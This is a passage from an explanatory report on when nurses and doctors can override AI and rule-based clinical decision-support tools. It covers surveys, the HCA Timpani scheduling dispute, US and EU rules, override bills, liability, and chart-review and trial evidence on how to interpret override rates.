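| Only with a doctor's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 85 |
| No | 31% | 78 |
| Other or no answer | 18% | 45 |

About two-thirds of the nurses who described such a conflict could not override on their own authority. They made up around 16% of everyone who took part. The union campaigns against many hospital uses of AI, and its respondents may not be typical of US nurses. The question also combined patient care with staffing, so some answers may be about schedules or patient numbers rather than clinical alerts. Nurses also reported what they believed they were allowed to do, which may differ from what the hospital believes, as the UC Davis case shows.

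The same union surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members in 2024. Among those whose workplaces used automated systems to predict outcomes, complications or discharge needs, 40% said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement, as Advisory Board (2024) reported. This is a weaker restriction than a ban on overriding, because a nurse who can't change a patient's risk score may still be free to ignore it. But if the hospital uses the score to decide how many nurses a ward needs, she has to work with staffing based on a score she thinks is wrong. In the same survey, 60% of nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

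Nurses may also hesitate to refuse because they think someone is watching. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reported a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their behaviour was tracked. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses at Kaiser said that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety.

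### The dispute over Timpani

The person affected by a recommendation may be unable to override it, even when someone else can. Nurses at HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, make this complaint about Timpani, a scheduling tool that HCA developed with the software company Palantir. Timpani assigns nurses to shifts, so it affects care indirectly, through the number and experience of the nurses on a ward. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*, HCA's Mangesh Patil said Timpani combines nurses' preferences, skills and experience with forecasts of patient numbers. He said HCA built it because nursing leaders said staffing and scheduling were their biggest challenge.

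In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report on tools of this kind. It draws on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources, and examines Timpani along with a patient-monitoring device and charting software. The report opens with a nurse called Susan, who had asked not to work a shift but has to, because she can't find anyone on staff with the power to override the scheduling system. Susan is a fictional composite of several nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the complaint but adds no evidence for it. Nurses who took part in the research said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row, according to *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the report carried by El Financiero.

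The AI Now Institute does not present itself as neutral. Its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* states that AI tools "are centralizing and obscuring decision making over health and care", so other accounts of Timpani are worth consulting. The most detailed one comes from the magazine Wired, and Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarizes it. HCA has introduced Timpani at roughly 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. The company answered several of the nurses' charges.

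| What nurses allege | What HCA says |
|---|---|
| Timpani ignores requests. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, asked for 50 particular shifts over four months and got different ones more than half the time. | HCA considers nurses' preferences and keeps improving Timpani in response to their feedback. |
| Nurses have to work on days they asked to have off. Lee Barker, a nurse in Missouri, says this had happened to essentially every nurse there within a year. | On average, Timpani schedules nurses on 1% of the days they ask to have off. |
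| Shifts have too few nurses or too few experienced ones. Retzloff says she delayed care for the sickest patients to guide junior colleagues. | More than 98% of schedules include a mix of skills and experience, and HCA does not aim to cut staffing at patients' expense. |
| Some local managers could once edit the schedules. They now have to send problems to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to them directly. | Nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions, and the software does not. |

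Some of these statements are compatible. If the 1% applied evenly, a nurse who asked for 50 days off in a year would have about a 40% chance of working at least one of them. Barker's account would still require unusually many requests or a hospital that does worse than average, and an average across 130 locations can include such a hospital. HCA's figure for experience depends on what it counts as a mix. A schedule can also look balanced when HCA publishes it, then lose its only experienced nurse when she falls ill.

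The statements about authority may be compatible too, since a nursing leader in Nashville can have the final say, as HCA maintains, while the manager who knows the ward has lost it. National Nurses United says more bluntly in *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) that Timpani removes local managers from staffing decisions and replaces them with a centralized office. If that is right, HCA has kept an override but moved it away from the people who can see when it is needed. Retzloff and Barker say that when the central team rejects an appeal, nurses who try to swap the shift succeed only about half the time.

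Both of them are leaders in National Nurses United, which represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses, although five nurses at other locations made similar complaints to Wired. HCA's figures come from an interested party as well. Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, wrote in a paper in July that Timpani had cut the time managers spend on scheduling, reduced the use of expensive contract nurses and improved retention. In the company's magazine, Kalli Lynch, a nurse coordinator in a neonatal unit, says the tool is easy to use and that she likes being able to enter preferences in the app. But Lynch uses Timpani to draw up staff schedules, while the complaints come from nurses whose shifts are scheduled with it.

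Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company in July, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about Timpani and that it made an audit impossible by routinely deleting the data used to build schedules. HCA had not formally responded in court by early October, so these allegations remain untested. The union at Barker's hospital has filed a grievance over scheduling preferences, which will probably go to arbitration. Nurses elsewhere are still campaigning against the tool. On 1 December, WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported plans for a protest in Tampa the next day to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir.

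### US federal rules on the software

US federal rules deal mainly with the software and leave hospitals to decide who may refuse its advice. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must work with the kind of medical information found in a patient's record, support a health professional's decision about care, and allow that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendation.

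The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in guidance how it applies these conditions. In the 2022 version, it treated an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a medical device, partly because a clinician has little time in an emergency to check the reasoning behind the alarm. In January 2026 the agency relaxed parts of the guidance. For example, it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

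The review condition covers whether a nurse can check the reasoning behind a recommendation, but it does not give her the authority to act on what she finds. Software could qualify for the exemption by showing her every fact behind a drug recommendation, even if her hospital requires her to follow it until a doctor agrees to override it. The FDA regulates the software, but hospital policy is largely outside its authority.

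The exemption also covers only advice to health professionals. Software that recommends a treatment to a patient or family carer counts as a medical device, even if the same recommendation to a nurse would be exempt. The difference makes sense if a family carer is less able than a nurse to judge whether advice about, for example, heart medicine is sound. But the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk apps, so carers can't assume that it has reviewed the ones they use.

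The federal certification criteria for health-record software, described earlier, dealt with feedback more directly, but they placed the duties on the software's developer. They did not require hospitals to read users' comments, and they did not protect a nurse whose comment annoyed her manager. The government's 2026 decision to ease the certification requirements gives hospitals less reason to rely on federal rules even for the basic record.

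### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organizations that use them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely.

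Article 26 requires the hospital or care provider to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. It must also keep any logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system in the workplace. The requirement for "authority" bears directly on Beebe's complaint. A hospital that assigned a nurse to oversee sepsis alerts, but punished her for reasonable refusals, would have trouble showing that it had given her the necessary authority.

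The Act does not, however, give this power to every nurse who sees an alert. A hospital could assign oversight to a doctor or a central team, much as HCA's nurses say their employer has done with scheduling. Whether a bedside nurse could override an alert would then depend on the hospital's rules and national employment law. Suppliers and hospitals can also meet the design requirements even if understaffing leaves nobody with time for oversight, although the duty to provide support gives a regulator some grounds to object.

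These provisions do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency triage and some software that allocates work to employees. The later date covers AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, so it would usually apply to a sepsis alert sold as a medical device.

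### Bills to protect a nurse's override

The California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026) would have addressed the nurse's position directly. Assembly member Liz Ortega introduced it in February 2026, legislators amended it nine times, and both houses passed it on 31 August. According to the Assembly's analysis of the April version (California Legislature, 2026), a hospital or clinic would have had to tell anyone using a decision-support system that workers providing direct care could override it. Workers could do so if they judged an override appropriate for the patient, or if it was necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. The April version added the reference to the standard of care, which would have tied the right to override to something courts already know how to assess.

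The bill would also have prohibited employers from retaliating against workers for using their professional judgement in patient care. According to the official digest published by CalMatters, the bill declared it state policy that these workers be free to make assessments and decisions within their scope of practice. A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to an earlier California Legislature analysis. This would have given someone in Beebe's position a way to dispute discipline, but it would have helped her less if the obstacle was a doctor's refusal.

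National Nurses United (2026) supported the bill as a set of "commonsense safeguards" that would let clinicians override AI and hold developers and hospitals responsible for harm. The California State Assembly committee that analysed the bill noted that many health professionals, including some who wrote to oppose it, see AI as a tool to support licensed staff. So both sides agreed that clinicians should remain in charge, but disagreed about what the law should do to enforce this.

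Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. He signed two related bills, AB 1979 and SB 503, which leave professional judgement with the clinician, according to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The explicit protections for a clinician who disagrees with an algorithm did not become law. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also approved other limits on AI at work, including on how employers use it to fire and monitor people. One of the new laws, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline a worker and requires a person to review the decision, according to Bot Mutiny. It would help a nurse whom software had marked for discipline, but it would not stop a manager from disciplining her for an override.

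A federal bill would go further than California's. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in October 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. According to a summary by Modern Action, hospitals and health plans that use AI decision-support tools would need written rules that allow quick overrides, and would have to train staff to use and override the tools. Each would also need a committee to oversee the tools, with non-managers as at least half its members. The training and the committee would address problems that a right to refuse alone does not, such as a nurse who does not know the policy or a tool that keeps producing the same bad advice. National Nurses United has also endorsed this bill, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bill had made no recorded progress beyond its introduction, according to congress.wiki's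 *Right to Override Act*.

Other state measures protect the nurse's role but don't give her much help when she disagrees with an AI system. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026) would prohibit hospitals from substituting AI for nursing services and would place AI decision support under a registered nurse's control. It would also make a nurse's violation of these provisions grounds for disciplining her, adding to her responsibilities as well as her authority. Legislators referred it to the Rules Committee in February 2026. Washington State has enacted HB 2155, which reserves titles such as "registered nurse" for licensed people (Nodell, 2026, *Sorry AI, you can’t call yourself a nurse*). The law bars chatbots from presenting themselves as nurses but does not settle what happens when a nurse disagrees with one.

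Older nursing law sometimes offers more practical protection. In Texas, a nurse can invoke "safe harbor" when an employer asks her to do something she believes would violate her duty to a patient. She asks in writing for other nurses to review the matter, and the law protects her from retaliation if she acts in good faith. Because the procedure concerns the requested conduct, it applies whether the request began with a doctor, a protocol or an algorithm. It would have suited Hart's situation quite well, except that he had only moments to decide.

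### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Hart could have given the fluids and the woman's lungs could have filled, or he could have refused and she could have died of untreated sepsis. In either case, under ordinary US negligence law, her family would have to show that someone failed to act as a reasonably careful professional would have, and that this caused the harm. The software's recommendation would be evidence on that question, but a nurse who follows an alert can still be sued, and one who refuses it is not automatically at fault.

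If the fluids had caused the harm, a court would consider what a careful nurse would have done after seeing the catheter. The hospital would usually be liable for its employees' negligence, and could itself be at fault for a protocol that made no allowance for dialysis patients. The family might also sue the software's developer. The developer could reply that the nurse should have overridden the recommendation, and that his failure to do so was a "superseding cause", a later event important enough to break the link between the software and the injury.

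This argument makes the human override a legal defence for the company that sold the software. It is most troubling where the nurse had little real power to refuse. If a hospital's rules had required Hart to give the fluids, blaming him for giving them would make him liable for not using a right he had only in name. According to CalMatters' digest, AB 2575 would have prevented developers and users of a decision-support system from arguing that a worker's failure to override it relieved them of liability. In a press release, National Nurses United described this as a way to stop companies from scapegoating health workers. The bill would not have made developers liable for every error, since the patient would still have had to prove the rest of the case. A separate California law, AB 316, already prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but blaming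 a nurse is a different argument.

If the refusal had caused the harm, Hart would have needed to show that it was reasonable. A chart note about the catheter and the risk to her lungs would have helped him much more than a record that he had dismissed an alert. AB 2575's ban on retaliation applied only to employers, so a patient harmed by a careless override could presumably still have sued. A law that barred such suits would probably leave patients unprotected against bad judgement.

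The two errors probably feel quite different to the nurse, even if the law treats them alike. If she follows the protocol, she can point to the hospital's policy and to colleagues who would have done the same, but if she refuses and is wrong, the record shows a timestamped warning with her name beside it. Clinicians quoted by Becker's Hospital Review warned that people will rely more heavily on the AI if hospitals penalize them for overriding it. Confusion over responsibility probably adds to this. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors.

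The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for an injured patient to claim compensation from the developer. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. National negligence rules will still apply to the nurse and the hospital.

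The fuller override record recommended earlier, with the user's identity, the reason for the override and the patient's outcome, is also useful to a lawyer. The Right to Override Act would limit the sharing of data that identifies the person who overrode a system, but according to congress.wiki, such data could still come out in malpractice and negligence cases. A hospital can remove names from the copy that its reviewers use to improve the software, but not from the patient's chart, which has to show who gave the treatment and why. A nurse thinking about a possible lawsuit may write a careful reason, since that is her best defence, or choose the vaguest option on the menu.

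## What an override rate does and does not show

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. The alert flags 16 of those 20, along with 98 of the other 980 patients. Of its 114 alerts, 16 are correct, so its positive predictive value is 14%.

Suppose one nurse always knows which patients have sepsis. She acts on the 16 real cases and overrides the 98 false alarms, so her override rate is 86%. A second nurse has stopped reading the alerts and overrides 86% of them at random.

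| | Nurse who is always right | Nurse who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 86% | 86% |
| Real cases she acts on | 16 | About 2 |
| Real cases she dismisses | 0 | About 14 |
| False alarms she acts on | 0 | About 14 |
| False alarms she dismisses | 98 | About 84 |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the two nurses apart. Checking whether the overrides were right helps less than one might expect, because when most alerts are wrong, even careless overrides are mostly right. About 84 of the second nurse's 98 overrides were of false alarms, so a reviewer would call 86% of them appropriate. Neither nurse's record includes the four patients with sepsis whom the software never flagged.

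The numbers in this example are close to real ones. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites an independent test of a widely used commercial sepsis model in which 12% of alerts were right and the model caught 33% of cases. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. A figure like that could come from staff who picked out the real cases perfectly or from staff who had given up on the alerts.

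The override rate also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same software would flag 80 of them and 90 of the other 900. The same perfect nurse would then override 53% of alerts instead of 86%.

An override rate is more useful when the hospital knows how often the alerts are right. If 98 of 114 alerts are false, a nurse who overrides 108 must have dismissed at least 10 real cases, and a nurse who overrides only 57 must have acted on at least 41 false alarms. If a nurse overrides 98 alerts, or 86%, the minimum for both errors is zero, so her override rate can look right even if she has made both.

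### What reviewers found in patients' charts

Researchers have reviewed patients' charts to judge whether each override was right. Most of this work dates from the 2000s and 2010s and deals with rule-based drug alerts, so it is more useful as a history of that software than as a guide to how people respond to a language model.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Overall override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varied even more, both between and within types of alert. The ranges below come from the review's study-by-study table, which doesn't always match the ranges in its abstract.

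| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors override allergy and kidney alerts at broadly similar rates, but they are usually right to override the allergy alerts and often wrong to override the kidney alerts. Many recorded allergies are out of date or were never allergies, such as the itching from opioids that triggered alerts and annoyed clinicians at Brigham and Women's. A test result showing poor kidney function is more likely to be accurate.

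One of the kidney studies looked at whether prescribers who override alerts often are also less likely to do so appropriately. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined three years of alerts at 36 primary care practices in Massachusetts. The alerts warned that a drug or dose was unsuitable for a patient with weak kidneys, and prescribers overrode 78.2% of the 4,120 alerts. The researchers then reviewed 289 overrides by prescribers who had each received more than 20 alerts, and judged 29.4% of these overrides appropriate.

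The 25 most frequent overriders in this group dismissed 95.0% of their alerts, and the rest dismissed 78.9%. But reviewers judged similar shares of their overrides appropriate, 28.4% for the top 25 and 31.6% for the rest. A hospital that retrained only the most frequent overriders would have reached the people responsible for many of the inappropriate overrides, because they received so many alerts, but it would have been wrong to assume that the others were choosing more carefully.

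Inappropriate overrides seem to put patients at risk. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive-care study that found 16.5 instances of actual or potential harm from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Part of that gap exists because reviewers call an override inappropriate when the alert warned of a real danger, so those patients were at higher risk to begin with. The gap shows that reviewers could recognize dangerous situations, but not how much of the harm doctors would have prevented by following the alerts.

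### Two studies in a Korean emergency department

The override rate can depend on how researchers count. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used computer logs from the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The department's software showed drug warnings as a line of text in the order screen, and doctors could carry on without responding. By the researchers' count, doctors overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts over 18 months.

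Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients, 68.6% for the least ill, and 86.4% for patients with cuts. Trainee doctors overrode 64.2% of their alerts and senior faculty 55.9%. The logs cannot show whether the senior doctors were more careful or prescribed for different patients.

For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed charts from the same department. They chose 20 drug alerts that doctors often overrode, then sampled 200 cases logged as overridden and 182 logged as not overridden. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert and each response was appropriate.

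A log of clicks can badly miscount overrides. The log counted 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but at least 155 of those were really overrides. The doctor had dropped the order when the warning appeared and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. With these cases included, the researchers counted 355 overrides, or 92.9% of the alerts. That rate doesn't describe the whole department, because the researchers had picked alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had also changed its supplier of drug rules since the earlier study.

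The reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient, and doctors overrode 15 of those 28. They could still score above 90% because nearly all of the other 354 alerts were safe to ignore. The second nurse's score had the same problem, but these doctors did better than chance, since they overrode 54% of the relevant alerts and 96% of the irrelevant ones.

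Even that much skill was not visible in the log. Of the alerts logged as overridden, 7% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those logged as accepted. Anyone relying on the log would have concluded that the doctors were responding more or less at random.

### Why reviewers disagree so widely

The accuracy of the alerts explains part of the spread. If nearly all of a system's warnings are wrong, nearly all overrides will be right, whoever makes them. A hospital that removes its useless alerts may therefore see the share of appropriate overrides fall, because it has removed the alerts that were easy to override correctly. The staff's judgement would then appear worse even if they made the same decisions about the remaining alerts.

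Reviewers also set different standards. The 0% for drug interactions in the table above comes from *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018), a study of six intensive care units at a US hospital. It covered alerts that doctors had overridden with the reason "inaccurate warning". Its reviewers judged an override of an interaction alert inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in the warning, however rare. Almost no override of an interaction alert could pass under that rule, and none of the 15 did. Many of the drug pairs can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the doctors may have thought the risk acceptable because intensive care patients are on heart monitors.

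In another intensive-care study from Poly and colleagues' review, by some of the same researchers and from overlapping months, 82% of overrides of interaction warnings were judged appropriate. That study included overrides made for any reason, whereas Rehr and colleagues included only those in which the doctor said the warning was wrong. A doctor can be right to go ahead with a risky combination but wrong to call the warning inaccurate.

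Rehr and colleagues mostly agreed with the doctors on the other alerts in their sample, judging 40 of 48 allergy overrides and 21 of 30 dose overrides appropriate. In one case, the software flagged a salt solution because the patient's record listed an allergy to heparin, a blood thinner, and the recorded heparin product contained salt water. Doctors gave "inaccurate warning" as the reason for only 1% of their overrides, so these figures are weak evidence about the other 99%.

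The share of overrides judged appropriate can differ between studies of the same kind of alert in the same years. Poly and colleagues list two studies of kidney alerts in outpatients between 2009 and 2011. The share was 12% in one and 29.4% in the other, by Cho and colleagues. For interaction alerts in the same three years, it was 12% in one study and 68.2% in another. Differences that large are hard to explain by the doctors' behavior alone.

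A reviewer who asks whether an alert was worth the interruption will also be more lenient about overrides than one who asks whether the guideline was followed. That may be why pharmacists at the teaching hospital described earlier objected to so few overrides of "very severe" alerts.

The chart may also not contain the doctor's reason for an override. In Cho and colleagues' study, prescribers most often said that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The reviewers accepted this in about a third of cases and sometimes had trouble finding evidence for it either way. They judged 36% of overrides appropriate for renewals, where the doctor has some history to go on, but only about 5% for new prescriptions.

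Reviewers often agree closely with one another, which researchers present as a sign of reliability, but high agreement shows only that two people applied the same rules in the same way. Poly and colleagues found kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. When Park and colleagues asked more broadly whether a doctor's response suited the patient's condition, kappa fell to 0.28, and they had to settle many cases by discussion. Their lower figure may better reflect how hard the judgement is.

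### More recent override rates

Recent figures vary just as widely. At the Shanghai hospital that Tang and colleagues studied, between 3% and 99% of flagged prescriptions went ahead, depending on how forcefully the system interrupted.

A doctor may also override an alert to deal with it later, which was the usual reason for overriding the kidney-disease alert that Samal and colleagues studied. Its override rate of 59.6% therefore greatly overstates how often doctors rejected the advice.

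*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024 that warned prescribers that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 37% of all the alerts, 4% of those in emergency care, and 57% of those in rheumatology, which treats joint disease.

Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with about 4% when the patient had not. Rheumatology patients often take these drugs for years, so rheumatologists' higher override rate may largely reflect who their patients are rather than stubbornness. Past use is not necessarily a good reason to continue, though, since a patient can take a painkiller for a long time before it causes a bleed.

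### The randomized trial of AI Consult

The best recent evidence on a language model comes from Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers could ignore advice from a tool called AI Consult after acknowledging a red pop-up. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visits.

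The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included return visits with unresolved symptoms, a need for unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 of the 353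 patients saw a clinician who had the tool.

So the trial did not show that AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. But it could not rule out a modest benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The panel rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the group with the tool, and found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. The tool used a 2025 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly. The result might be different with a better model or in a clinic where care was weaker to begin with.

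Random assignment makes this a fair test of giving clinicians the tool, including every override they made. The test doesn't show what would have happened if they had followed more of the advice, so the researchers looked at what clinicians did with the most serious warnings.

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. It also judged that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were not justified. The paper's diagram of what happened to each alert shows a more complicated picture than clinicians rejecting good advice nearly three times in four.

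| What the clinician did | Alerts | Advice sound | Advice neutral | Advice unsafe or inappropriate | Decisions judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 | 6 | 9 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 532 | 25 | 16 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 206 | 9 | 17 | 18 (8%) |

Clinicians followed none of the advice in 23.2% of cases. In most of the 716 unjustified decisions (487), they followed part of the advice rather than refusing it. In 214 they did not follow it, and in 15 they followed it fully when the panel thought they should not have.

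The large middle row also makes the override rate ambiguous, so two hospitals could report different rates for identical behaviour. The rate is 23% if only outright refusals count, and 80% if partial changes count too, such as the nurse giving five units of insulin instead of eight.

Clinicians showed some ability to recognize bad advice. They refused 17 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice (40%) and 206 of the 918 sound pieces (22%). But they fully followed both kinds at almost the same rate, 21% for bad advice and 20% for sound advice. With only 42 cases, a few different decisions would noticeably change the percentages for bad advice.

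The panel's verdicts also have limits, because its physicians were not in the room and AI Consult doesn't ask clinicians why they override it. The panel might have had no way of knowing that a patient had said she couldn't pay for a test, or that the clinician had examined her and written nothing down. Partial adherence is especially hard to judge afterwards. A clinician who treats the infection but doesn't order the blood test may have forgotten it, or may have agreed with the patient to do it if the fever lasts.

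The verdicts also seem to depend heavily on whether the panel approved of the advice. The panel approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, and the advice was sound in the same number of those cases. This is a reasonable way to judge, but it makes it hard to recognize when a clinician had good reason to reject advice that looked sensible.

Still, good reasons that nobody wrote down probably don't explain all 214 unjustified refusals. Even if they explained half, clinicians would have wrongly refused the advice in more than 100 of 1,000 cases that the software had marked as critical to safety.

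### Why comparing patients' outcomes misleads

A simple comparison of patient outcomes can't replace the reviewers, because caregivers don't choose at random which advice to override. Patients whose caregivers accepted the advice might do better than those whose caregivers overrode it, even if overriding did no harm.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 insulin doses. For 900 patients who are eating normally, the recommended dose causes dangerously low glucose 2% of the time. For the other 100, who are barely eating, it would do so 20% of the time, but nurses notice and cut the dose, which lowers the rate to 10%. In the log, low glucose would follow 10% of overrides and 2% of acceptances. Overriding would look five times as dangerous as accepting, even though it halved the risk for the patients whose doses were cut.

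The error can also make the software look better than it is, as in the dispute over TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a study that monitored 590,736 patients with TREWS. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls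 this a trial that showed reduced mortality, but the patients were grouped by how clinicians responded to the alerts, not assigned to groups.

A clinician who already suspects sepsis will probably confirm the alert and treat the patient quickly. The patient may do well because of that suspicion, with the alert adding nothing. A patient with vague symptoms is more likely to get both a late confirmation and late treatment. This is called confounding, where a third factor, here the clinician's suspicion, affects both the response to the alert and the outcome.

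Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tried to show how large the effect could be. They took records of more than 650,000 emergency visits in two health systems and invented an alert that went off at a random moment. Among patients with sepsis who already had a blood lactate result above a low threshold, they put 60% in a "prompt response" group. The other patients with sepsis went into the comparison group. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis.

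No clinician saw this alert, so it couldn't have helped anyone. Yet in one health system, 3.3% of the "prompt response" group died, compared with 6.4% of the other group. In the second health system, the figures were 3.6% and 5.1%. The difference disappeared after adjusting for whether a patient had a lactate result.

Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied on behalf of TREWS in *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*. They argued that the critics had created the result by tying the imaginary response so tightly to the lactate test, and that real clinicians don't behave that way. In their own data, 73.6% of patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly already had a lactate order, compared with 64.6% of the others. For blood cultures, which look for bacteria, the figures were 70.1% and 51.4%. When they adjusted for these orders and for how busy the hospital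 was, the difference in death rates shrank from 3.3 percentage points to 2.7.

Both teams had a stake in the argument. Two of the critics had co-founded a rival company, and Suchi Saria, one of the TREWS researchers, is affiliated with the company Bayesian Health. The evidence supports the reply's claim that the coin-toss exercise exaggerated the problem. But the reply also gives evidence that the problem exists, since clinicians who confirmed alerts promptly had more often begun looking for sepsis beforehand. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure suspicion directly, and a test order captures only part of it, because a doctor may worry about a patient for an hour before ordering anything.

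The 2.7 points may therefore include a real benefit, but the study can't show how large it is. Even with perfect adjustment, the study would measure only the benefit of responding to a TREWS alert early instead of late, while hospitals care about the benefit of having TREWS instead of no alert.

### What to measure instead

To judge how well caregivers use a system, a hospital needs separate override rates for correct and incorrect recommendations. Caregivers with good judgement override incorrect recommendations much more often than correct ones.

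| | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse who is always right | 0% | 100% |
| Nurse who overrides at random | 86% | 86% |
| Korean emergency department (relevant and irrelevant alerts) | 54% | 96% |
| AI Consult red alerts (outright refusals only) | 22% | 40% |

The last two rows cover different kinds of software and use different definitions, so they can't be used to rank the Korean doctors against the Kenyan clinicians. Each row is useful mainly for comparing with a later measurement of the same system.

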